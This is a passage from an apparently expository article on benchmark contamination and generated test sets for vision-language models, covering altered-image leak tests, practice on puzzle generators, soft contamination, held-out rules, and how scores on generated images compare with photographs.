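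The main experiments also used an unusually strong leak, because the models trained on the test items at the end of training and in some cases on nothing else. To simulate an earlier leak, the team mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA's 665,000 instruction examples and trained for one epoch. This model scored 51.8 percent on the original images and 50.0 percent on the altered ones. The team counts this as a detection, but the difference is eight images, which is probably within the range expected by chance. The leak also didn't raise the score on the originals, where the clean model got 52.0 percent. Nobody trained a VLM from scratch with leaked items, which would have been far more expensive.

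A drop on altered images doesn't always mean an inflated score. After one epoch of LoRA fine-tuning on the mixture of six benchmarks, LLaVA's score fell from 52.0 to 45.9 percent on the original RealWorldQA images and from 56.4 to 41.6 percent on the altered ones. The test flags this model, although its benchmark score went down. Part of the fall may be general damage from fine-tuning. Memorisation could still have improved its performance on some items while the damage reduced it on others, since, as Hou and colleagues point out, opposite changes cancel out in an average. Separating the two effects would require another copy of the model, trained in the same way on similar items that aren't in the test.

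Finally, the method works only if the answer depends on the picture and the edit changes the correct answer. Yang and colleagues also edit benchmark images but keep the answer the same. GPT-4o's score on SEEDBench fell from 77.6 to 70.9 percent when they added irrelevant objects and rose to 78.1 percent when they removed some. A model that recalled the old answer would still be right after either edit, so these score changes mostly reflect how cluttered the picture is.

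### Swapping the answer in a generated scene

A generator can make altered images without an image model or human filtering. In the three-shape scene from the first section, the red circle is leftmost and the blue square is on the right. Swapping their colors keeps every outline in place but changes the answer to "What color is the leftmost shape?" from "red" to "blue". The new image is about as hard as the old one, so a model that hasn't trained on the original should score about the same on both. For ShapeCodeBench, the evaluator could change one radius by 20 pixels and check whether the model still writes the old number.

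This can reveal much more than a comparison with fresh items when the model is already good at the task. As in the previous section, suppose it recalls a share *r* of the published answers and gets a share *p* of all other items right, so that its published score is only *r*(1 − *p*) above its fresh one. If it also gives the old answer when it sees the swapped version of an item it recalls, the gap is larger:

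```
published items     = r + (1 − r)p
swapped items       = (1 − r)p
published − swapped = r
```

If the model recalls 10 percent of the items and otherwise gets 90 percent right, it scores 91 percent on the published items, 90 on fresh ones and 81 on swapped ones. The leak therefore produces a gap of 1 point between published and fresh items, and 10 points between published and swapped ones. But the swapped comparison works only if the swapped picture is similar enough to the original to trigger the memory. If the model treats the picture as new, it will score about 90 percent on the swapped items too. Park and colleagues found this problem in their own data, where a few altered images looked so different from the originals that contaminated models could answer both versions correctly.

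The evaluator should also swap the colours in a set of fresh items. The model can't remember those scenes, so any change in score comes from the swap itself. It also helps to count how often the model gives the answer that was correct before the swap. A model that confuses left and right would call the swapped scene "red" too, so the count suggests memorisation only if it is higher for published items than for fresh ones.

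### Running a positive control on your own items

Benchmark papers often report checking for contamination and finding none. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), for example, measured how much of each question's text reappeared in the answers of seven models. The overlap was about 20 to 24 percent, and no item reached the usual warning level of 50 percent. This is reassuring only if a model trained on those items would have exceeded 50 percent, and a model that had memorized just the final diagnoses might not have done so.

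A builder can answer this kind of question with an open-weight VLM and a few copies of it:

1. Leave one copy untouched.
2. Train another on the frozen items, mixed with ordinary training data.
3. Train a third in the same way, but replace the frozen items with an equal number from other seeds.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with each item appearing once, three times, ten times and 30 times.
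5. Run the leakage test on every copy, using the same settings and the same rule for flagging a model.

The third copy shows how much of the effect comes from practice on the generator or damage from fine-tuning rather than memory of the frozen items. A good test should flag only the second copy. Scoring the copies on both frozen and fresh items shows how many points each leak adds to the score.

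The builder can then report, for example, "The swap test found no leakage in this model. In our control, it detected leaks that raised the score by 4 points or more but missed smaller ones." If the test misses leakage even in the copy trained on every item 30 times, the builder should report that the test doesn't work on this benchmark, not that the model is free of leakage.

The result may not carry over to a much larger or closed model. Earlier experiments reviewed by Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models make more use of memorized test items, so a small control model may understate how much a leak helps a large one. Later training can also hide memorization, as it may have done in the distilled models that Anand tested. A round of ordinary training after the leak would make the control more realistic and show whether the test still works once the model has been trained on other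 data.

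## When a model has practised on the generator itself

A model that scores the same on a published set and a fresh one may still have trained on millions of other items from the same generator. Such training is easy to arrange because a generator with a scorer makes training data as quickly as test data. Some builders intend both uses. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) offers 94 kinds of generated text puzzle, most of them in 14 languages, for both training and evaluating models.

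Researchers disagree about whether practising on the generator should count as distributional contamination. The answer depends partly on how well the practice carries over to other tasks.

### Reinforcement learning on generated puzzles

Developers mostly use generated puzzles for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a puzzle several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more probable, so nobody has to write worked solutions. If a model tries to sort a list eight times and succeeds three times, training makes the choices behind the three successes more likely and those behind the five failures less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that list because no attempt scored better than another.

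*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) released more than 100 text generators for this purpose, covering algebra, logic, graphs and games. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced 400 generators that adjust their difficulty to the model's performance. For example, a sorting generator starts with its shortest lists. Once the model gets at least 90 percent of the hardest current level right, the generator adds a harder level, and when the range grows too wide, it drops the easiest. Fixed difficulty ranges worked less well. With an easy range, the model soon solved everything and stopped learning, and with a wide one, most problems were too easy or too hard to be useful.

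In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a suite of 300 generators for visual tasks such as finding a route through a maze or completing a pattern. They made 5,000 training items for each of 250 tasks and kept the other 50 for testing. The models answer with images or videos, so the results may not carry over to VLMs, which answer in text.

### How far the practice carries over

Stojanovski and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on one category of puzzle at a time and tested them on others. The table gives some of the results, in percent correct.

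| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Algebra | ARC-style grids, as text | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Games | ARC-style grids, as text | 6.5 | 4.3 |

Some of the gains are large, but they may come partly from the answer format. The training also rewarded correct formatting, and a model that learns to format its answers correctly will score higher in every category. The starting score of 0.8 percent in geometry could be due to unreadable answers as well as wrong ones. The losses on the grids are small, but they show that practice on one kind of puzzle doesn't necessarily help with another.

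Results on outside benchmarks were also mixed. After training on generated mathematics puzzles, Qwen rose from 48.5 to 58.2 percent on MATH, while a Llama model of the same size rose from 45.1 to 46.2. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, both gained half a point, well within the margin of error. Qwen's gain on MATH may partly reflect problems it had memorised before this training, since a related Qwen model could recite more than half of a well-known selection of MATH problems.

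Zeng and colleagues tested whether variety matters more than quantity. They set aside 50 of their 400 generators and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the rest. Scores on the 50 unseen generators kept rising with the number of training generators, even though a single generator can produce unlimited problems. In a separate run, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on all 400, which raised its average score across six outside benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training instead raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computation.

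The visual suite shows how this kind of training can change a leaderboard. The table compares Wan2.2, an open video model, before and after training on the 250 tasks, with two closed models that presumably had no access to this data. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | 50 tasks with training data | 50 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 before training | 0.157 | 0.207 |
| Wan2.2 after training | 0.808 | 0.532 |
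| Nano Banana Pro | 0.480 | 0.648 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.451 | 0.547 |

Over all 100 tasks, the trained Wan2.2 comes first with 0.670, ahead of Nano Banana Pro with 0.564. On the held-out tasks, four closed models, including Nano Banana Pro and Seedance 2.0, beat the trained Wan2.2. All the items in both columns are new, so comparing frozen and fresh items would not have revealed any problem with the overall ranking.

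Some of what Wan2.2 learned in training still generalised to the held-out tasks. Its score rose by 0.651 on the familiar tasks and by half as much, 0.325, on the held-out ones. Across the nine models that Xu and colleagues trained, the average gain was 0.401 on familiar tasks and 0.179 on held-out ones, or 45 percent as much.

Training on more tasks helped little on the held-out tasks. A version of Wan2.2 trained on an earlier suite of 150 tasks scored 0.548 and 0.486 on the same two halves, so moving to the larger suite added 0.26 on tasks with training data but only 0.05 on the held-out ones. This comparison may understate the larger suite's benefit, because half of its tasks are reworked versions of the old ones, and the earlier model may have trained on early versions of some held-out tasks.

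Xu and colleagues also looked for signs that models had memorized templates. When they rephrased the instructions given to another trained model, SenseNova-U1, its score stayed at 0.64. Flipping or rotating the pictures lowered the score only to 0.61, while removing them cut it to 0.06. The model evidently used the pictures and did not depend on a particular wording. But these changes keep the task the same, so they can't show how the model would handle a task it had never practised.

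The trained Wan2.2 also improved on seven outside benchmarks, with gains from 3.4 points on RISE-Video (62.8 to 66.2) to 28 points on V-ReasonBench (10.2 to 38.2). For selected examples, the researchers searched the training set for similar pictures and instructions and found nothing that looked alike. This makes copying unlikely in those cases, although two puzzles can follow the same rule without looking alike.

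In the last experiment, a smaller Wan2.2 model that had already been trained on the suite received reinforcement learning on 50 of the familiar tasks. Its score rose by 0.078 on those tasks and by 0.077 on the held-out ones. These figures are rough because each task had only five test items, but nearly all of the improvement seems to have carried over here. Practice on a generator can therefore produce anything from narrow familiarity to broadly useful skill, and you can't tell which from the score on the practiced tasks.

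### Whether practice should count

Srivastava and colleagues, who built BeyondBench, argue that learning a general strategy from similar problems is the ability a generated test measures. A child who has worked through hundreds of long divisions and can do a new one knows long division, and the practice is no reason to discount the child's exam result.

Angulo and colleagues object to how people interpret the score. A high score shows that a model can solve problems from a given template, but readers usually take it as evidence of a wider ability, such as reasoning about pictures in general. That evidence is weaker when the model has mastered the template through practice.

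The two positions are compatible if the claim is narrow enough. A test of counting circles predicts how well a model counts circles, whether or not the model has practised. But when readers take an average over 100 generated tasks as a measure of visual reasoning, those tasks stand in for thousands that nobody tested. Once a model has practised on the 100, its average no longer predicts how well it would do on the others, as the Wan2.2 ranking shows.

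François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure. Skill depends on prior knowledge and experience, so a developer with unlimited training data can raise a system's skill as far as they like without making it any better at learning. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skills. If one system solves a grid puzzle after three examples and another after a million practice puzzles, they get the same score even though the first learned more efficiently.

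For the original ARC, Chollet therefore wrote the puzzles by hand, gave only a few examples of each, and chose tasks that he thought would be hard to generate more data for. By this standard, a public generator is a very poor test of intelligence, because developers can use it to produce training examples of the same kind as the test puzzles.

But the argument has less force for someone choosing a model to read engineering drawings, who needs to know how well it reads them, not how it learned. Some researchers go further and think AI developers can reasonably aim to bring every common task into the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) accept this aim as legitimate, but reply that evaluators should then state openly that the test no longer measures performance on unfamiliar problems. They add that a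 model that fills gaps between known cases may still fail on a new kind of case.

### Near-equivalent items in training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched training data for text items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, and they call training on such items soft contamination. They studied Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. They computed embeddings for all of its later-stage training data and a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test item, they took close matches and had another language model judge whether the training item posed the same problem or a more general one that included it.

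A search of the pretraining data found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the CodeForces competition problems checked. The real CodeForces share could be higher, because the search covered little of the data and the judge missed some true matches. Standard decontamination filters, all applied together, removed only 10.9 percent of the matches for CodeForces and 0.6 percent for MBPP.

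To measure the effect, the team trained Olmo 3 on copies or near-equivalents of half of each benchmark, then tested it on both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark. MuSR contains reasoning questions about generated stories, including murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic contains generated logic-grid puzzles. The figures are percent correct.

| Benchmark | Training items | Before | Half used in training | Other half | Control, before and after |
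|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | Near-equivalents | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded items | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP | Near-equivalents | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, training on 125 stories raised the score on the other 125 by about 20 points. An evaluator comparing scores on the two halves would have found a gap of less than one point and no sign of a leak. Training on other documents with similar embeddings didn't produce this gain, so a similar topic alone was not enough to cause it.

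Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR result shallow generalization, because the gain reached the rest of the benchmark but not the control. However, Olmo 3 scored only 28.3 percent on the control, close to the 24 percent expected from guessing, so a real improvement in this kind of reasoning might not have shown up there. Reworded puzzles hardly raised the ZebraLogic score, and Olmo's original training data already contained about half of the ZebraLogic test set word for word. On MBPP, near-equivalents raised the score on the control, another set of Python problems called HumanEval, by nearly 12 points. One would expect this if the model had learned something about programming, as BeyondBench would argue.

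In a further experiment, the team tried to add a realistic number of equivalents. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are equivalents of any given MBPP problem, and added equivalents of each MuSR story at that rate. All three models tested scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than after clean training. However, the models saw more equivalents than the estimate suggests, because the team added equivalents of 125 stories at once, making up 5 percent of the data, and trained the models on that data ten times. The rate also comes from short Python exercises, which are common on the web, whereas the team found no equivalents of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched.

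### What ARC's puzzles show about familiarity

ARC was meant to resist practice, but Chollet and colleagues think models have now learned its format well enough to improve their performance. Their test software presents the grids as arrays of digits, without mentioning ARC or colors. Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta" in its reasoning, which matches ARC's color code. The model had evidently trained on a good deal of ARC material.

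Chollet and colleagues describe a kind of overfitting that doesn't require any leak. Reasoning models can solve problems somewhat beyond what they have trained on, so private puzzles that closely resemble the public ones no longer give much protection. The researchers believe this is happening on the first two versions of ARC, but they can't tell whether developers did it deliberately or how many points it adds. ARC's puzzles also turned out to be less resistant to data generation than Chollet had hoped. The team that won the 2025 competition used a lot of synthetic training data.

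The foundation behind ARC replaced the grids with games in ARC-AGI-3. In March 2026, leading models scored below 1 percent. Rodionov (2026) reports in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 99 on the 25 public games by July. The score compares how many actions an agent needs with how many people need when playing for the first time. In its most efficient run, the agent finished all 183 levels in 7,758 actions, compared with 17,135 for people.

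OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the games became public. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers and blocked web searches, but he acknowledges that the model could still have recognized a game from its appearance. He therefore treats the result as saturation of the public set only. Other high scores on the public games are even weaker evidence, because they are self-reported to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* and ARC Prize doesn't normally check them.

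A newer model has since done as well on unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on the semi-private set with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model selects.

Memorizing the public games can't explain a score of 99.9 percent on different games. Familiarity with the format might still have helped, since a developer can build practice games in the same style, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did. By Chollet's definition, the score alone therefore doesn't show how efficiently the model learned to play. The result is still strong evidence that the model can work out unfamiliar games of this kind.

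### Holding back more than seeds

To test how far a model's skill extends, the builder has to hold back from training something broader than individual seeds, such as a range of values, a combination, a drawing style, a rule or a whole generator.

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested held-out values by training image generators from scratch on simple shapes. Models trained on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels drew sizes between those values correctly 96.8 percent of the time, but sizes outside the range only 51.5 percent. Training on eight times as many images didn't improve accuracy outside the range beyond noise. VLMs read pictures instead of drawing them and start from far more data, so the numbers may not apply to them, but the result is a reason to test values outside the public range as well as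 inside it.

CLEVR has included a test of held-out combinations from the start. In one version of its data, cubes are always gray, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan. In the other version, the two shapes swap colors. A model trained on the first version should do equally well on the second if it has learned color and shape separately, but will do worse if it has learned that cubes are never red.

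*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to CLEVR's questions. It takes phrases from CLEVR, such as "the same size as the brown cube", and puts them into kinds of question where they never appear in CLEVR. Models that scored about 97 to 99 percent on CLEVR often failed on the new questions, although they had practised every part of them. A network built from separate modules for each operation did badly even when the researchers gave it the correct program. A fresh set of CLEVR questions would not have revealed this weakness, because the generator only combines phrases in the ways its templates allow.

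Sethi and colleagues found that the variety of combinations in training matters more than the number of images. Models that saw many combinations a few times each did better on new combinations than models that saw few combinations many times. A test is therefore easier if its builder publishes nearly all the combinations and holds back only a handful.

A held-out drawing style keeps the scene and the answer but changes the appearance, for example from flat shapes to pencil sketches. The puzzles in 14 languages are a close parallel in text, because the same seed gives the same problem in each language. Qwen3-14B solved 54.2 percent in English, 48.3 percent in Chinese and 40.9 percent in Swahili. The model may read Swahili less well, so the drop doesn't prove that it overfitted to English puzzles. A new drawing style can also lower scores if its lines are harder to see, so people should take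 the test in both styles too.

The most demanding test within a single generator uses rules held out of training. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, built 36 kinds of grid puzzle, each with a program that produces new versions. In one kind, an object moves up by 1 to 30 cells. Varying the distance tests whether a model can apply the rule reliably, but the rule is the same in every version. If a developer trained a model on all 36 kinds, new versions would no longer test whether it can discover a rule.

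A second generator for the same skill, written by people who haven't seen the first one's code, differs from the first in many ways at once. A lower score on it doesn't identify which difference is responsible, but it can reveal that the model depends on details the first builder never thought to vary.

### A design with numbers

Suppose a builder's generator has 40 question rules, 48 shape-color pairings (six shapes in eight colors) and four drawing styles. Before releasing it, the builder randomly chooses 20 rules, 12 pairings and one style to keep private. Another team writes a second generator from a short description of the skill being tested. The evaluator then runs five test sets of 1,000 items each. Each set changes only one thing, except the set made by the second generator.

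The held-out parts may happen to be harder, so the evaluator also tests an older model, released before the generator, as a control. The scores below are invented.

| Test set | New model | Older model | Extra loss of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public parts, fresh seeds | 90 | 60 | – |
| Held-out pairings | 88 | 59 | 1 |
| Held-out style | 84 | 57 | 3 |
| Held-out rules | 66 | 58 | 22 |
| Second generator | 63 | 54 | 21 |

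The new model loses 24 points when the rules change, and the older one loses 2. This extra loss of 22 points shrinks the new model's lead from 30 points on the public parts to 8 on the held-out rules, so only about a quarter of that lead carries over. The extra losses for pairings and style could be due to chance, because each has a margin of error of about 5 points with 1,000 items sampled per set.

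For rules, the margin depends mainly on how many there are. If scores differ from rule to rule with a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing 20 public rules with 20 private ones gives a margin of about 12 points. Subtracting the older model's score on each rule helps if the two models find the same rules hard. With a correlation of 0.8, the margin falls to about 8 points:

```
spread of the difference, per rule = 20 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 12.6
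standard error                     = 12.6 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 4.0
95% margin                         = 1.96 × 4.0 = 7.8
```

An extra loss of 22 points is well outside that margin. If the builder had held back only five rules and published 35, the margin would be about 12 points, and adding more items per rule would hardly reduce it.

A model scoring 90 percent and one scoring 60 may react differently to the same change, even if neither has practised on the generator. The evaluator can check this by training an open-weight VLM on the public half and comparing its losses with those of an untrained copy. One trained copy isn't enough, because the random seed can affect the result. Sethi and colleagues trained the same model ten times to draw rotated arrows, changing only the seed. Four of the ten handled every angle outside the training range, while three failed badly on the angles farthest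 from it.

The disclosure form should list the loss for each of the five sets separately, since an average would hide the one that matters. After testing a closed model, the builder should publish the held-out rules and hold back different ones next time. That takes more work than choosing new seeds, because someone has to write and check the new rules by hand.

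## What generated images can and cannot say about photographs and real documents

Even a second generator, written by people who never saw the first, makes its pictures with drawing code. A company that wants a model to read delivery notes or count stock on a shelf also needs to know whether a high score on drawn scenes predicts a high score on photographs and scanned pages. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for the general question of whether a score measures the ability it is meant to measure.

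The main alternative to a generated benchmark is a naturalistic one, which uses existing photographs, documents, charts or exam figures. Its items are closer to real use but are costly to label, hard to replace and often already online.

### Expert labor against free answers

The best argument for generating a test set is the labor needed to build a good naturalistic one. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 questions about images that biologists work with, such as gels, cell counts and maps of plasmids (small rings of DNA). Building it took 31 specialists, most of them with doctoral-level training. At least one other expert answered each question without seeing the original answer, taking 16 minutes on average, and the team dropped any item on which the experts couldn't agree. For its VISTA benchmark, Scale Labs collected 1,200 visual tasks from 148 contributors and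 kept 758.

Less careful builders end up with wrong answers. Lau and colleagues cite an audit estimating that 29 percent of the biology and chemistry items in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, have untrustworthy answers. An expert has to fix each one. If a naturalistic set leaks, its builders have to repeat all the collection and checking, whereas builders with a generator only have to run it with new seeds.

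Real images contain traps that a generator could draw, but that its author wouldn't think to include without having seen them first. One VIALS item asks for the molecular weight of spot 22 on a gel, where the printed "22", the arrow and the faint spot sit at slightly different heights. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a rerun of the benchmark with newer models and image tools, reports that Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times and still answered 50 to 70 kilodaltons instead of 40 to 50. It had apparently measured from the label and arrow, not the spot.

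Naturalistic items also test visual perception and knowledge together, which CLEVR's plain shapes can't do. Someone reading a gel has to know which lane holds the reference markers and then see where the markers are, and a test that doesn't require that knowledge can't show whether a model can do both.

It is less clear that models fail for lack of knowledge. Lau and colleagues had a language model sort each VLM's failures by main cause. Between 83 and 93 percent were errors in reading the image, most commonly miscounting, and at most 6.4 percent came from applying the wrong scientific principle. This favors generated tests, which measure counting and locating best. But the categories overlap. A miscount of bacterial colonies may come from a mistaken idea of what a colony looks like rather than from poor counting.

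Real images don't guarantee that a benchmark resembles real work. Experts who didn't know the source of the items judged that 63 percent of the VIALS images looked like professional work, compared with 22 percent of the images from Humanity's Last Exam.

### Chess pieces, rendered and photographed

The cleanest way to test whether scores carry over is to show a model the same scene both as a rendering and as a photograph. Arnould and colleagues did this with 80 of their chess-counting scenes, ten for each number of pieces from one to eight, by recreating them with real pieces.

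They then averaged each model's answers for each number of pieces, over the ten scenes and several prompt wordings. For each model, they correlated the eight average counts for the renderings with the eight for the photographs. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The correlation was above 0.99 for six of the eight models. For Gemma3-4B it was 0.93, and for Gemma3-12B it was 0.64, using the version of the measure that compares only the order of the averages.

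The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any model that gives bigger numbers for fuller boards will do well on this measure. Suppose a model counts perfectly in renderings but reports twice the true number in photographs. Its averages are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 for the renderings, and twice those values for the photographs. The correlation is exactly 1, although every answer about a photograph is wrong.

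The low correlation for Gemma3-12B is more informative. If the model's average count had risen steadily with the number of pieces in both the renderings and the photographs, the order would have matched and the correlation would have been 1. So the average count must not have risen steadily in at least one of the two sets, and for this model at least, one kind of picture is a poor substitute for the other.

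The same 80 scenes could be more useful if the evaluator compared each model's results on the two versions of each scene. If a model is right on one version and wrong on the other in a fifth of the pairs, 80 pairs are enough to measure the difference in accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 pairs to within about 4. The models tested date from early 2025, so the comparison needs repeating with newer ones anyway.

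### The odd one out, in grids and in photographs

*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes SalBench, a test set with a synthetic part and a natural part. Each picture contains many similar objects and one that stands out, and the model has to name the feature that makes that object different. The synthetic part has 2,514 pictures of simple shapes in a seven-by-seven grid, and the natural part has 2,001 photographs covering nearly 400 kinds of object.

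The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for the basic version of the task. An F1 score penalizes both missing a feature and naming a wrong one.

| Model | Synthetic grids | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 88.8 | 41.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 86.7 | 48.2 |

Realism may not explain all of the 40-point drop from grids to photographs, because the two halves also differ as tests. A model chooses among three features for the grids and seven for the photographs. Each grid has exactly one unusual feature, but in 47 percent of the photographs the odd object differs in both color and something else, and a model that names only the color loses credit.

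A fairer comparison could use the roughly 740 of the same photographs in which the odd object differs in color alone. If these were run with the same three options as the grids and compared with the color grids, realism would be the main remaining difference.

The models' rankings on the two halves are more similar than their scores. Based on the published scores, the rank correlation across all 18 models is about 0.7. Someone who used the grids to choose a model would usually have chosen a decent one, but would have been badly wrong about how often it would succeed on the other half.

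### VRIQ and a reversed ranking

A newer comparison shows that the ranking can also fail. For *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) wrote or adapted 788 puzzles made of geometric shapes and 603 made of realistic objects and scenes. Both sets cover the same five categories, such as completing a sequence or finding the odd one out. A Python program generated the rotation puzzles in the geometric set, so they are a current test on generated images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

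| | Abstract, all five categories | Natural, all five categories | Abstract rotation (generated) | Natural rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 70.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 35.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3 | 78.2 | 55.1 | 80.4 |
| Average of 17 other models | 26.8 | 41.3 | 25.8 | 35.2 |
| People | 90.3 | 97.7 | 93.3 | 98.3 |

Most models scored higher on the natural puzzles than on the abstract ones, the opposite of the SalBench result. People also scored higher on the natural puzzles, so some of the difference is probably because those puzzles are simpler. The abstract set has the greater risk of leakage because it includes puzzles adapted from public exams, so leakage doesn't explain the difference.

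Across the 20 models in the main results, the rank correlation between the natural and abstract sets is about 0.8, but the top three models on the natural set rank in reverse order on the abstract one. The correlation is high because strong models beat weak ones on both sets, so it is little help to a buyer choosing among the strong models.

The rotation puzzles are the clearest case. A buyer who looked only at the generated items would choose GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored nearly 30 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the natural items, it scored 45 points less than Gemini, about the same as the average for the older models. Raising its reasoning effort from medium to high didn't change its score there. Image tools might help, since OpenAI's older o3 went from 40.2 to 91.8 percent on the natural rotation puzzles when it could crop and turn the pictures with code.

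These comparisons are limited because each model answered each puzzle only once, and some of the "natural" pictures came from an image model. The two sets are also matched by category, not puzzle by puzzle, as Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues point out. Still, a gap of 45 points on sets of 97 and 198 puzzles is far too large to be chance.

### Why a correlation across models proves little

Builders of synthetic benchmarks often defend them by showing that models rank similarly on an established test. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this for AutumnBench, a set of 129 tasks in small grid worlds whose rules the player has to discover. AutumnBench isn't a vision test, since models read the grids as text, but builders of image benchmarks make the same argument.

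The rank correlation was 0.89 with SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark from the first section, and 0.26 with AIME, a mathematics contest. Warrier and colleagues think this pattern makes sense, because fixing software requires learning how an unfamiliar system behaves and contest mathematics doesn't. They also warn that the samples are small. The 0.89 figure is based on six models and is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.99, so there are probably too few models to distinguish it from 0.26.

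AutumnBench's correlation with TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, was 0.50, based on three models. Two of them scored 19.9 and 19.4 percent on AutumnBench. If those two had swapped ranks, which a difference of one task could have caused, the correlation would have been 1. The outside test can also be faulty. OpenAI found that models had seen SWE-bench Verified's tasks in training, so a correlation with its scores may partly reflect how much each model memorized.

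Testing more models would narrow the range but wouldn't make the argument sound. Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, so almost any two tests will rank them similarly. The scores in this table are invented.

| Invented model | Counting in generated scenes | Counting in photographs | History quiz, no pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 12 | 41 |
| B | 45 | 18 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 25 | 68 |
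| D | 85 | 38 | 82 |
| E | 95 | 41 | 90 |

The generated scores and the photograph scores rank the models identically, and their ordinary correlation is above 0.99. Scores on a history quiz match the photograph scores equally well on both measures, so this agreement alone does not show that a test measures counting. It also does not show that a model will score as well on photographs as on generated images. Model E scored 95 percent on the generated images but gets most photographs wrong.

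Now suppose that the developer of a sixth model, F, trains it heavily on the generator. F scores 96 on the generated scenes and 20 on the photographs, which ranks it first on one test and fourth of six on the other. The rank correlation over all six models is still 0.66, which a paper could report as moderate agreement. The correlation among the first five models was real, but it didn't extend to a model trained heavily on the generator.

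A better way to test whether results on generated images carry over to photographs and real documents is to show each model the same content in both forms and report the difference in accuracy. If a benchmark builder has only separate test sets, it helps to check whether scores on generated images still predict scores on natural ones among models that do about equally well on text. The builder can also fit the relation between the two scores on older models, then publish a prediction for the next model before testing it.

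### Staged photographs and other middle options

Besides drawing black circles or using pictures from the web, a builder can have a generator choose a scene and a person set it up and photograph it, as in the chess experiment. Nobody has to label the photograph, because the generator's list already contains the answer, and no model can have trained on a picture taken last week. This method is slower, though. If staging and checking a scene takes two minutes, 1,000 scenes take 33 hours. The scenes are also limited to what fits on a table, and if a person misplaces a knight, the listed answer becomes wrong and the code can't detect the error.

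Specialists can instead supply new pictures from their own work. Some of the VIALS images are unpublished laboratory results, and Lau and colleagues checked that the tasks weren't already online. Such pictures keep the clutter and the need for expert knowledge, but they bring back the cost of experts. The set also isn't renewable, because there may be no more unpublished gels to replace those that companies' models have already seen.

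Image models produce realistic pictures faster. *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) used one to expand a set of 60 hand-built Bongard problems, puzzles in which six pictures on the left share a concept that six on the right lack. For example, each picture on the left might show arrows pointing in different directions, while each one on the right shows arrows pointing the same way. A vision-language model described the original photographs, a language model wrote 15 variations of each description, and the image model turned them into pictures. Recombining the pictures gave 5,400 puzzles.

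Unlike a renderer, an image model asked for "three red circles" might draw four, so the answer is no longer certain. Two people therefore checked every picture and rejected 30.2 percent. They agreed on only 77.3 percent of the pictures, so some doubtful ones probably remain. When the team deliberately put one rejected picture on each side of the puzzles, average accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points, depending on the model tested.

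The team also dropped six of the 60 original problems because the image model couldn't draw enough good examples. This could bias the benchmark, since the concepts an image model can't draw may be among the hardest for VLMs to recognize.

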